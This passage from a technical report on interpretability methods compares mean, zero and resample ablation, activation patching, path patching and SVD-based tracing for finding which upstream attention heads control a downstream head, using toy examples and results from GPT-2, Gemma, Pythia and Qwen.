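Li and Subramani chose the sets of components before comparing the ablations, so that correlation measures whether mean and zero ablation agree about the damage from ablating a given set. A sweep has to rank individual heads, and the two ablations could disagree about that ranking even if they agree about the sets. Each set also contained many components, and in the two Gemma models more than 90% of them were MLPs under one of the two selection methods. When Li and Subramani ablated sets of individual MLP neurons, the correlation fell to between 0.80 and 0.86 for the corresponding sets.

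Mean and zero ablation differ most when an experiment keeps a few components and ablates everything else, because zero ablation then removes the constant contribution of every ablated component, while mean ablation preserves it. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, used both methods to shrink GPT-2 small for a single task, such as completing the acronym in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". With mean ablation, they kept just two attention heads and all the MLPs, and the reduced model still predicted the third letter correctly on every validation prompt. With zero ablation, they could remove only about 20% of the non-embedding parameters before accuracy collapsed.

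So for this task, 142 of the 144 heads could each be replaced with a fixed vector, but the model needed many of those vectors. Zero ablation alone would suggest that the task depends on many heads, and mean ablation alone would suggest that it depends on two. Both are right, because zero ablation tests whether the task depends on a head's output at all, while mean ablation tests only whether it depends on how that output varies across inputs.

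*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to languages with little training data, found a similar split. Removing its chosen heads lowered accuracy under both methods. Results were more erratic when the experimenters kept only one set of heads and replaced all the others with zeros. One comparison set did well in this test, even though removing it did little harm. The experimenters suggest that other heads may duplicate that set's function, or that zeroing the rest removed some interference.

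Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, searched for the smallest set of activations a model needs to perform string operations such as copying or reversing. The sets they found using zero ablation reproduced the model's behavior less faithfully than those they found using mean ablation. Even when a set found using zero ablation was highly faithful, it contained noticeably different activations from the set found using mean ablation.

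A sweep replaces only one head per run, so the loss of many constants at once should affect it less than it affects these experiments. Zero ablation can still cause problems in a sweep, however, because the low rank correlation for zeros in Li and Janson's table and the conflict over head 3 in Gemma both came from ablating components one at a time.

Before interpreting a disagreement between the two methods, it is worth checking for a programming error that is easy to make with either. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes code that tries to remove a head by zeroing one block of numbers in the attention layer's final output. By that point the output matrix has mixed the heads together, so the code removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with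 those from correct code, and the two versions shared none of their five highest-ranked heads. Correct code either makes the replacement before the output matrix or computes each head's contribution separately and subtracts it.

### The case for zero ablation

Zero ablation shows what would happen if the head weren't there, which mean ablation can't show. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that zeroing a head is equivalent to deleting it, while mean-ablating it is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed bias. Rebuilding a behavior from nothing requires supplying those biases too, and zero ablation shows which ones are needed.

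Constant contributions can also help explain a downstream head's behavior. In the example above, the constant head added 2 points to the first token's score. Suppose that token is a name and the constant head's vector makes the downstream head's query match names in general. The vector then helps explain why the downstream head attends to names at all, but not why it prefers Mary to John. A mean-ablation sweep would omit the constant head, so a reader who took the sweep's list as complete would be misled.

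Zero ablation is also more convenient because it doesn't need a reference dataset. A suitable dataset isn't always available, and a poor one can make mean ablation uninformative. *Thinking Sparks!* reports that, with one reference set, a model's score fell from about 60 to about 50 both when the heads linked to reasoning were ablated and when a comparison group was.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, so no set of components is the correct circuit for a group of prompts until one says how to ablate everything else. If the task about Mary and John includes working out that a name should come next, one should use zeros. If the task takes that as given and consists only of choosing the right name, one should use means from similar sentences.

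Miller and colleagues' best evidence comes from compiled transformers like the one described earlier. Conmy and colleagues had used these models to benchmark automatic circuit searches. They defined the right answer as the connections the model needs when all others are replaced with zeros, but their searches replaced connections with values from other inputs. Information that is the same in every input, such as token positions, is kept when the replacement comes from another input but lost when it is zero, so the searches left out connections that the benchmark required. Miller and colleagues made the benchmark and the searches use the same kind of replacement, and made two of the searches ablate connections instead of whole components. All three searches then recovered the right answer perfectly. Much of their apparent error had come from the mismatch between the two kinds of replacement.

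One objection is that this isn't really a contrast between zeros and means, since a mean over general text also removes the information that a name is due. That is largely true, and it helps to think of zero as one more reference value. If $\mu_{\text{task}}$ is the average over similar sentences and $\mu_{\text{text}}$ the average over general text, the head's output has three parts:

$$u = (u - \mu_{\text{task}}) + (\mu_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{text}}) + \mu_{\text{text}}$$

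Replacing a head's output with its task mean removes only what varies between prompts within the task. Using the general mean also removes what the task's prompts have in common but text in general does not. Only zero ablation also removes the head's average output across all text. That average is of little interest for most questions about what a sentence means to a model, but it may be the most important part for questions about what the model needs in order to function.

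### Running both

Mean ablation should be the main test for finding collaborators, because they are defined by output that depends on the input. Comparing the results with a second sweep that uses zeros is also informative, and it requires no new data and only a different replacement vector in the code.

A head with a large effect under both methods probably supplies information about the text. If the effect is large only under mean ablation, the head may output almost nothing on these prompts but be active elsewhere. If the effect is large only under zero ablation, the head may contribute a constant that the downstream head depends on, or zeroing its output may have caused damage unrelated to its normal role.

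Scaling the average helps to separate those last two explanations. Replace the head's output with $\alpha\mu$ and lower $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 in a few steps, so that the replacement moves gradually from the mean to zeros. In the simple setting of the derivation, with one mean at every position, the difference between any two keys' scores changes in a straight line:

$$s_{it} - s_{ik} = z_i^\top \Omega\,(z_t - z_k) + \alpha\,\mu^\top \Omega\,(z_t - z_k)$$

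In the constant-head example, the first token's score falls from 4 to 3 to 2 as $\alpha$ goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0, and its weight falls from 0.936 to 0.844 to 0.665. Scores that change almost linearly with $\alpha$ therefore suggest an ordinary constant contribution. If the scores hardly change until $\alpha$ is close to zero and then shift abruptly, LayerNorm or an intermediate component is probably reacting to an unusual input, and the head's high rank under zero ablation is weak evidence of what the downstream head normally relies on.

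## Mean ablation compared with activation patching

Zero ablation and mean ablation both replace the upstream head's output with a vector that no single text produced. Activation patching replaces it with the head's output on a second prompt, so a researcher can control what the replacement contains by choosing that prompt.

### The procedure

A patching sweep needs only a small change to the code for a mean-ablation sweep:

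1. Choose a first prompt, on which the downstream head shows the attention in question, and a second prompt to compare it with.
2. Run the model on the second prompt and store every upstream head's output at every position.
3. Run the model on the first prompt, but put one upstream head's stored output in place of its own. Recompute everything after it.
4. Record the downstream head's attention pattern and compare it with the clean one.
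5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each upstream head.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same loop, usually with the model's output as the measure. It also suggests measuring something inside the model, such as how much attention a Name Mover Head pays to the name it should copy, to find the components that control that head.

If the second prompt is drawn at random from a dataset, the procedure is resample ablation. In a matched patch, the second prompt instead differs from the first in one chosen respect. Many papers use "resample ablation" for both, so it helps to check how the researchers picked the second prompt.

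A toy case shows how the results of mean ablation and activation patching can differ. The downstream head chooses between Mary and John, and one upstream head adds 3 to the score of whichever name is not repeated. The first prompt repeats John. In the reference dataset, half the prompts repeat John and half repeat Mary.

| Replacement for the upstream head's output | Scores for Mary and John | Weight on Mary |
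|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0 | 0.953 |
| Mean over the reference dataset | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.500 |
| Output on a prompt that repeats John | 3, 0 | 0.953 |
| Output on a prompt that repeats Mary | 0, 3 | 0.047 |

Mean ablation leaves the downstream head with no preference between the names. Patching in activations from a matched prompt that repeats Mary reverses the preference. Resample ablation has no effect on half the draws and reverses the preference on the other half.

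### What each method asks

In the earlier notation, the upstream head's output is $u(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$, and mean ablation removes $\delta(x)$. Patching from a second prompt $x'$ removes

$$u(x) - u(x') = \delta(x) - \delta(x')$$

Patching a head's output between matched prompts cancels anything the head writes on both, so the patch tests whether the head carries one specific difference between the prompts. Mean ablation tests whether anything that varies in the head's output matters to the downstream head.

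Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden. It misses components that detect a political leader, or that detect that the answer should be a country, because these do the same thing on both prompts. Suppose the downstream head attends to the name because an upstream head marks it as a politician's. Patching the upstream head would show no effect, even though the downstream head relies on it. Mean ablation would detect this reliance if the reference dataset contained other kinds of text, but not if every reference prompt were about a political leader.

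A matched patch can, however, show what kind of information a head supplies. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the Name Movers attend to Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter sentences like this, and two of them are especially useful together:

- In "Mary and John … Mary", the right answer changes from Mary to John and also from the first name to the second.
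- In "John and Mary … Mary", the right answer also changes from Mary to John, but it is still the first name.

An upstream head that only signals "attend to the first of the two names" writes the same output on the original sentence and on the second alternative, so only a patch from the first alternative would move the Name Movers' attention. For a head that signals "avoid John" by name, either patch would move their attention. A mean-ablation sweep would probably rank both heads high without distinguishing them.

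However, the results depend heavily on the second prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared replacing words in the prompt with adding random noise to the token embeddings, which requires no second prompt. In experiments that scored the model's output on the task about Mary and John, the two approaches led to different sets of important heads, and the search missed the Name Movers. Heimersheim and Nanda report that noise has fallen out of favor, partly because the model can still answer correctly if the noise is slightly too weak.

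### The two directions of patching

So far the first prompt has been the clean one, which produces the attention in question, and the second has been a corrupted one, which doesn't. Putting an output from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the attention breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. The reverse, which they call denoising, puts an output from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether the attention returns.

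The two directions can give different results when two upstream heads, A and B, both affect where a downstream head attends. Suppose the downstream head splits its attention between a target token and one other token, whose score is always 0. The target's score is 4 in the clean run, which gives it a weight of 0.982, and 0 in the corrupted run, which gives it a weight of 0.500. The table shows the result of patching only one of the two heads.

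| How the target gets its score | Weight after corrupting one head in the clean run | Weight after restoring one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: 4 points if both heads have their clean output | 0.982 → 0.500 | 0.500 → 0.500 |
| OR: 4 points if either head has its clean output | 0.982 → 0.982 | 0.500 → 0.982 |
| Sum: 2 points from each head | 0.982 → 0.881 | 0.500 → 0.881 |

Corrupting one head reveals both members of an AND arrangement but neither member of an OR arrangement. Restoring one head does the reverse.

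AND arrangements arise easily in attention because a score is the product of a query and a key. If one upstream head supplies the query's half of a match and another supplies the key's half, restoring only one of them won't restore the match. The second half can also come from the prompt itself. For example, an induction head needs both a previous-token head's output and a current token that occurred earlier. If the corrupted prompt is unrelated text, restoring the previous-token head's output has little effect because the current token no longer matches. Restoration is more sensitive when fewer words differ between the prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such narrow changes for exploratory work.

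OR arrangements arise when two heads supply the same signal and either is enough. They can also involve backup heads, which take over when another head fails.

Like noising, a mean-ablation sweep starts from a clean run and tests what breaks, so it can find both heads in an AND arrangement but can miss both in an OR arrangement. Automatic searches that remove components have the same weakness. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a one-layer transformer with two heads in an OR arrangement, and none of the three search methods it studied identified both.

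In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose running both noising and denoising and comparing the results. They prove that, in idealised cases, noising fully recovers AND and sum arrangements, while denoising fully recovers OR and sum arrangements. A link that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR, and one that both find belongs to a sum.

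This classification requires comparable thresholds in the two directions, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In the table above, the heads that add their contributions change the weight by 0.101 in one direction and 0.381 in the other, because the clean pattern is nearly saturated. A threshold of 0.2 would wrongly label them an OR arrangement. Using log-odds avoids the problem here, since they change by exactly 2 in both directions.

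*How LLMs Are Persuaded* used both directions to trace what controls a later head's attention. In its multiple-choice tasks, a few "decision heads" copy whichever answer option they attend to, and a persuasive passage can redirect them to a wrong option. The researchers made a second version of each passage with the persuasive keywords anonymised. They swapped attention outputs at the answer-option tokens between the two versions, one layer at a time.

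In both directions, patching had a large effect on the answer at only a few middle layers. Patching those layers also changed the option-token feature that the decision heads' keys use to select an option. When the researchers held the decision heads' attention patterns fixed, the effect on the answer largely disappeared. When they copied only the altered patterns into a fresh run, much of the effect returned. So those middle layers affected the answer mainly by changing where the decision heads attended.

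The strongest effects generally came from several layers before the decision heads. The layers immediately before them mattered much less, so a search limited to neighbouring layers would have missed most of the dependence. But these patches replaced whole attention layers, so they don't show how much each upstream head contributed. When the researchers patched a small set of heads from those layers together, the model's answers changed substantially.

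### Costs and risks

Matched patching takes more preparation than mean ablation because each test prompt needs a partner that lines up with it token by token, with names in the same positions. If the tokenizer splits one name into two pieces and leaves its counterpart whole, every later position shifts by one, and the patch puts outputs in the wrong places. Mean ablation also requires aligned positions when it uses per-position means, but it doesn't require paired prompts.

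The two methods use a similar amount of compute. Activation patching needs one extra run per test prompt to store the second prompt's outputs, and then both methods need one run per upstream head.

Resample ablation doesn't need carefully matched pairs, but its results vary with the draw. In the toy case about Mary and John, the weight on Mary is either 0.953 or 0.047, so one draw gives a drop of either 0 or 0.905. The average drop is 0.453, with a standard deviation of the same size. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard error to 0.14, but the sweep then takes ten times as many runs. Using many test prompts and drawing a different second prompt for each avoids the extra runs. With 100 test prompts, the standard error is about 0.045 for the same number of runs as mean ablation. Using the same draws for every upstream head also makes the heads easier to compare.

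An important advantage of resample ablation is that every replacement is an output the head really produces. A mean may match none of these outputs, which creates the risk of spoofing described in the previous section. The mean can also hide a dependence by falling halfway between two real outputs. Suppose an upstream head adds 4 to the target token's score on half of all prompts, including the test prompt, and nothing on the rest. The only other token has a score of 0.

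- With the clean output, the target's score is 4 and its weight is 0.982.
- Mean ablation leaves 2 of the 4 points, so the weight is still 0.881.
- Resample ablation leaves 4 points on half the draws and none on the other half, for an average weight of 0.741.

The attention weight therefore drops by 0.101 under mean ablation and by an average of 0.241 under resample ablation. The average score is 2 in both cases, but softmax is nonlinear, so the weight at the average score differs from the average of the weights.

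Resample ablation also tends to disturb the model more. If $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the reference dataset,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x) - u(x') \rVert^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \delta(x) \rVert^2$$

so a random replacement typically lies about 1.4 times as far from the clean output as the mean does. Effect sizes from the two methods need separate thresholds. The rankings may still be similar, since in Li and Janson's comparison both methods agreed about equally well with matched prompts.

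A replacement from a real prompt can also push the model towards a particular wrong answer. In the toy case, the patch from a prompt that repeats Mary removed the signal favoring Mary and added one favoring John. The log-odds of attending to Mary fell from 3 to −3, twice as far as under mean ablation. The larger drop is easier to detect, but it no longer measures the effect of removing the information alone.

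*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a compromise between mean ablation and a matched patch. It sorts prompts into a high-count and a low-count condition, then replaces a head's output with its mean over clean prompts from the opposite condition. Averaging removes most of the accidental differences between prompts and keeps the difference between the conditions. The study reports the high-to-low and low-to-high results separately, because averaging them can hide a weak effect in one direction. Its experiments measure the model's output, but the same replacement would work in a sweep that measures a downstream head's attention, as long as the prompts can be sorted into two groups and aligned by position.

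### A case of agreement and a case of disagreement

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) compared mean and resample ablation on a head in Pythia-1.4B that helps the model continue sequences, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday". They ablated the head on ordinary text, found where this made the next token harder to predict, and calculated how much of the added loss came from each kind of behavior. For resample ablation, they averaged the results over several random draws.

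| Behavior | Share of added loss, mean ablation | Share of added loss, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a sequence | 27% | 30% |
| Completing an acronym | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Choosing a later item in a sequence | 10% | 11% |
| Copying an earlier token | 8.4% | 6.2% |

These figures come from runs in which every later component could respond to the ablation, as in a sweep. The two methods largely agree on what the head does. But the figures are shares of each method's total, so the totals could differ substantially. The experiment also covers only one head and measures prediction loss, so it is weak evidence that the methods would rank upstream heads similarly by their effect on a later head's attention.

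Miller and colleagues tested a proposed circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They ablated everything outside the circuit and counted how often the model still ranked the correct sport above the other two. When they switched from mean ablation to what they call resample ablation, the circuit's score fell to zero.

This is because each second prompt named an athlete from a different sport, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they instead replaced all its activations with those from the second prompt, it was never right, because those activations always came from a prompt about another sport.

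In this report's terms, that was a matched patch rather than resample ablation. If the second athlete had been drawn at random from three equally common sports, the replaced model would have been right about a third of the time, because a third of the draws would have shared the first athlete's sport. So a score of zero shows only that the opposing information from outside the circuit was stronger, and the circuit may still carry information about the right sport. Miller and colleagues add that the original researchers were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

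The results differed less on the sentences about Mary and John, for which Miller and colleagues drew replacements from three-name sentences, which don't favor either answer in the same way. The circuit still scored lower with these replacements than with means when they replaced whole components, but the difference was not statistically significant when they replaced the connections between components.

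All these tests scored the model's output. In a sweep, the opposing signal comes from only one head and is much weaker, but it can still affect how the results are interpreted. If a matched patch moves attention from Mary to John, part of the effect may come from the inserted signal for John, so a mean ablation is a useful comparison.

### Heads that pass ablation tests but fail to transfer

A head can be necessary for a behavior without carrying information that works elsewhere. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke used zero ablation to find heads that each task needed, and checked that a simple classifier could read information about the task from their outputs. Quirke then restored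 a head's original output after ablation to see whether this repaired the damage, and finally moved the output into a prompt that asked for a different computation.

In Qwen2.5-7B, one head passed the first three tests for clock-time problems. Restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Quirke then patched its output from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control patch between two prompts that asked for the same computation raised the corresponding log-probability by 1.338. The first patch had therefore transferred something broader about the prompt than an instruction to add.

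None of the heads Quirke put through the full test cleanly transferred a computation. The tests covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. To check whether this kind of intervention could succeed at all, Quirke tried a different vector, known to represent a task. It raised success on a comparison task in Qwen from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The failures therefore don't prove that the heads carry no transferable instruction, since the test may not be sensitive enough to detect one when the prompt already specifies another computation.

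Quirke measured the model's answers rather than a later head's attention, but the problem also applies to a sweep. A large effect under mean ablation shows that the downstream head relies on the upstream head. To claim that the upstream head supplies a particular signal, such as "avoid John", one should patch in its output from a prompt that repeats Mary and check that the Name Movers' attention moves to John. A control patch should come from another sentence that repeats John, with a different place and object. If the control changes the attention just as much, the upstream head's effect isn't specific to the repeated name.

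### Choosing a method

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend activation patching over ablation in most situations. Their advice makes sense when a researcher already has a specific difference to trace. Researchers often don't have one when they start looking for the earlier heads that a later head relies on, and a matched patch can miss heads that supply something the researcher didn't think to vary. Mean ablation is therefore the better first step, though matched patches are better for then finding out what the top heads contribute.

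| Situation | Method | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| First sweep over all upstream heads | Mean ablation, with reference prompts similar to the test prompts | Misses heads that can substitute for each other |
| Confirming what a top-ranked head supplies | Matched patch into the clean run, with a control patch that keeps the named property the same | Tests only the difference between the two prompts |
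| Two or more heads may supply the same signal | Matched patch of clean outputs into the corrupted run | Misses heads that work only in combination |
| The mean may be unlike any real output | Resample ablation, with a different draw for each test prompt | Needs many prompts, and its effects tend to be larger |
| No matched pairs, but the prompts fall into two groups | Mean over the opposite group, in both directions | The groups may differ in more than the property of interest |
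| No matched prompts or groups | Mean ablation, then resample ablation of the top heads | Shows dependence, but not what information the head supplies |

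## Testing whether the link is direct, and by which input

A sweep measures an upstream head's total effect on the downstream head, because every component between them can respond to the ablation. Part of that effect may be direct, meaning the downstream head reads what the upstream head wrote. The rest is mediated, meaning the upstream head changes the output of another head or an MLP, and the downstream head reads that output.

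To separate direct from indirect effects, a researcher holds everything between the two heads at its clean output and replaces the upstream head's contribution only where the downstream head reads it. Doing this separately for the query and the keys shows which of them the upstream head acts through.

### Replacing one input at a time

This test doesn't need a second prompt, because the sweep has already supplied a mean. Let $\delta_i = u_i - \mu_i$ be the part of the upstream head's output at position $i$ that mean ablation removes. Removing it only from the query, or only from the keys, gives the scores

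$$s^{\text{query}}_{ij} = (x_i - \delta_i)^\top \Omega\, x_j \qquad\qquad s^{\text{key}}_{ij} = x_i^\top \Omega\,(x_j - \delta_j)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the intact model on the test prompt. Save the upstream head's output and the residual stream that enters the downstream head's layer.
2. Subtract $\delta_i$ from a copy of the stream at the attending position, apply LayerNorm to the copy and compute the query from it.
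3. Combine this query with the clean keys, apply the softmax and compare the result with the clean pattern.
4. Repeat with the clean query, subtracting $\delta_j$ at every position the head could attend to.

The model runs only once per prompt, and the rest is arithmetic on saved vectors, so testing all the top heads from a sweep takes very little compute. Step 4 changes all the keys because the softmax makes each attention weight depend on every key. Changing one key at a time then shows at which positions the upstream head's output matters.

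This test keeps only the components between the two heads fixed, unlike the pattern-preserving ablation ruled out in the first section, which reuses the downstream head's own attention pattern.

Suppose the downstream head's attention scores are 3 for Mary and 0 for John. An upstream head contributes 1 point of that difference by writing directly into the query and the other 2 through an intermediate head.

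| Where the mean replaces the upstream head's output | Mary's lead | Weight on Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 0.953 |
| In the downstream head's keys | 3 | 0.953 |
| In the downstream head's query | 2 | 0.881 |
| In the intermediate head's input | 1 | 0.731 |
| Everywhere, as in a sweep | 0 | 0.500 |

The direct effect lowers the weight by 0.072 and the mediated effect by 0.222, but the total drop is 0.453. The drops in log-odds add up here (1 + 2 = 3), so log-odds are the better measure for dividing an effect between routes.

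Even log-odds won't always add up. If the mean replaces the upstream head's output in both the query and the keys, the score changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij} = -\delta_i^\top \Omega\, x_j - x_i^\top \Omega\, \delta_j + \delta_i^\top \Omega\, \delta_j$$

The last term is an interaction. Suppose the upstream head supplies both halves of a match that contributes 3 points. Removing the query half, the key half, or both loses the same 3 points. The first-layer heads that Catruna and Radoi studied acted on the query and the key together, so they are likely to show this interaction.

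If the direct effect is small and the total effect is large, one can look for the intermediate component that carries the effect by ablating the upstream head again while holding a single component at its clean output. If the downstream head's attention pattern largely recovers, most of the effect passes through that component. When several components carry the effect in parallel, one has to hold them all at their clean outputs at the same time.

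### Path patching

The test above simplifies path patching, a technique that Wang and colleagues developed to find which heads control the Name Movers. Their version takes four runs:

1. Run the original sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run the matching three-name sentence and save every head's output.
3. Run the original sentence again, holding every head at its output from run 1 except one upstream head, which gets its output from run 2. Save the query that the Name Mover computes.
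4. Run the original sentence once more with only that query replaced. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the model's output.

The third run recomputes the MLPs and LayerNorm, so a route from the upstream head through an MLP to the Name Mover counts as direct, but a route through another head doesn't. The four-step test on a saved residual stream excludes both kinds of route. Comparing the two results shows how much of an effect passes through MLPs.

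Using a mean instead of the three-name sentence makes run 2 unnecessary. Run 4 is also unnecessary if we measure the Name Mover's attention, because we can compute the new pattern from the query saved in run 3 and the clean keys.

### The heads that steer the Name Movers

Wang and colleagues had already identified three Name Movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, by patching the direct path from each head to the output. The average attention weight from the last token to the correct name in these heads was 0.59. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that produced this preference.

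They tested only the queries. They skipped the values because the Name Movers seemed to copy whatever name they attended to, and the keys because Mary's name comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contained little information about the task.

For each earlier head, they patched its path into the Name Movers' queries on more than 200 pairs of sentences and measured the difference between the logits for Mary and John. The difference dropped significantly when they patched the paths from L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10, which are the four S-Inhibition Heads.

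Wang and colleagues measured attention only afterwards, with all four heads patched at once. The Name Movers' attention then fell below its clean level for Mary and rose for the first John. This experiment doesn't measure how much each patched head contributed to the change.

The researchers also tested what information the S-Inhibition Heads write. These heads' average attention to the second John is 0.51, and their output could identify the repeated name or where it first occurred. The researchers patched in the four heads' outputs from sentences that changed the name, the position or both, and let the patch affect all later heads. The table shows the logit difference, which is positive when the model gives Mary a higher logit than John.

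| Position information | Original name | Unrelated name | Other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 2.45 | 1.77 |
| Reversed | −0.99 | −1.96 | −3.16 |

Position and name both matter, but position matters more. A sum of the two effects fits the table well, with position contributing 2.31 in either direction and the name 0.99. When both pointed the wrong way, the Name Movers attended to the first John instead of Mary.

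### Heads further back

A sweep for a Name Mover should also find heads that have no direct route into its query. The S-Inhibition Heads get the position of the first John from heads that write at the second John. A head's output stays at the position where the head writes it, so those heads can affect the last token's query only if another head moves the information there.

Patching paths into the S-Inhibition Heads' values revealed four earlier heads that feed them. Two of these, L0H1 and L3H0, attend from the second John to the first. The other two, L5H5 and L6H9, are induction heads that attend to the token after the first John, and they rely on the previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 for their keys. Wang and colleagues also looked for heads that feed the induction heads' queries, an alternative route Olsson and colleagues had described in GPT-2, but found no significant effect on this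 task.

Patching the S-Inhibition Heads lowered the logit difference, and patching those four heads from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of that drop. Patching them from sentences where only the names changed had less than 8% of that effect. The position information therefore seems to come from these four heads, and the S-Inhibition Heads pass it on.

L0H1 and L3H0 also seemed to affect the S-Inhibition Heads' keys, in the opposite direction from their effect on the values. A total effect would combine the two and could make a head look less important than either effect would alone.

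### Low-rank channels

Ablation and patching change what a head writes. Other methods look for the link in the model's weights or in the vectors from a single clean run.

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split up the matrix that turns what a head reads into what it writes. In GPT-2 small, this matrix is a sum of 64 parts, each of which responds to one input direction and produces one output direction. Merullo and colleagues scored how well each part of each S-Inhibition Head lined up with the directions that the Name Mover L9H9 reads in its query. One part of L8H6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average, and the scores for the other S-Inhibition Heads were similarly concentrated.

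The researchers then deleted one part at a time from the model's weights and measured L9H9's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. Deleting a head's highest-scoring part generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, except for L7H3, where the deletion had little effect on its own. These tests measured each head's effect on attention, which path patching had not done, but each deletion removed only one direction of a head's output and allowed the outputs of the heads in between to change.

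Merullo and colleagues also replaced L8H10's output with different multiples of a single direction. Multiples with one sign made L9H9 avoid the first name, and multiples with the opposite sign made it avoid the second, whichever names the sentence contained. The channel therefore carries a position, which agrees with the larger of the two effects in Wang and colleagues' table. In a task with longer lists, one direction could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. Three directions together could move it to any object, until the lists reached about nine or ten items.

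The researchers started from pairs of heads that earlier work had linked. They found no comparable channel from previous-token heads to induction heads' keys, so a link can exist without being confined to one or two directions. They also couldn't compute the score for queries and keys in models with rotary position embeddings.

### Attention-causal communication

In their 2024 study, Franco and Crovella looked for the directions a head used on one sentence. They applied the SVD to the downstream head's own matrix, $\Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^\top$, and combined it with the vectors from a particular prompt:

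$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top p_k)(q_k^\top x_j)$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score before scaling. Most of the 64 terms roughly cancel. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less, which usually left 20 or fewer terms and often just two or three. They then measured how much each upstream head wrote along the remaining directions.

Without this filter, many heads appeared to contribute to the Name Movers' queries. With the filter, L8H6 stood out for both L9H9 and L10H0, and L7H3 and L7H9 also appeared for L9H9. In the full trace, 52% of the heads on the most frequent links belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit's heads.

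Some heads need many directions. L3H0, which has to recognise two identical tokens, used a broad set, while L4H11 mainly used one to find the previous token. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) supports the general approach with theory and experiments, concluding that these directions tend to match the features a head uses, provided the model represents the features linearly.

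In 2025, Franco and Crovella defined this precisely as a problem they call attention-causal communication. The aim is to find the fewest upstream components and directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written along those directions. Their algorithm first picks the smallest set of singular directions that accounts for the head's relative attention, then the smallest set of components that accounts for it within those directions. The resulting circuits performed about as well as those from earlier methods.

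The 2026 version by Franco and colleagues treats each combination of a component and a direction as a separate candidate:

1. Choose a head and the pair of tokens between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all upstream components.
3. Project each output onto each singular direction to get the candidates.
4. Rank the candidates by their contribution to the attention weight, then remove them from the top until the weight falls below a threshold.

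For the keys, step 4 removes a candidate at every position the head could attend to. Most of the resulting links use a single direction. The method handles rotary embeddings by applying the rotation to the token vectors and leaving $\Omega$ fixed.

These traces give the keys a larger role in the account of the Name Movers than Wang and colleagues had assumed. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote the same feature at "Kelly", where L9H9 computes a key. A language model described this feature as marking the second item in a parallel pair. L8H6 wrote the matching feature at the last token, so L9H9 attended to "Kelly". The traces also change the account of L8H6, which on this reading directs attention towards the second name as much as away from the first.

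The signals L9H9 receives also depend on the order of the names. When the correct name comes first, as in the sentence about Mary and John, it can't be the second item, and L9H9 instead receives signals that reflect more general sentence structure. A sweep for L9H9 should therefore report the two orders separately, because an average could hide an upstream head that matters for only one of them.

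The descriptions of these features are tentative. A language model wrote them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had descriptions that passed a statistical test. The algorithm also fixes its ranking before removing anything, so it may not find the smallest set. It doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal.

A more important difference when comparing the results with a sweep is that the algorithm subtracts a component's whole contribution along a direction. Like zero ablation, this removes the part that is the same for every text. Subtracting each upstream head's mean before computing the candidates would bring the trace closer to this report's definition of a collaborator.

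### QK attribution

Anthropic's method explains an attention score by features instead of heads. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. With the stream written as a sum of feature directions $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, plus a bias and an error, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top \Omega\, d_b + \text{terms with the bias or error}$$

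Each term pairs a feature at the attending position with a feature at the attended one. The researchers sort the terms by size to find the largest. They also compute how much each attention head contributes to the links between features in neighbouring layers. This shows which heads' scores are worth explaining.

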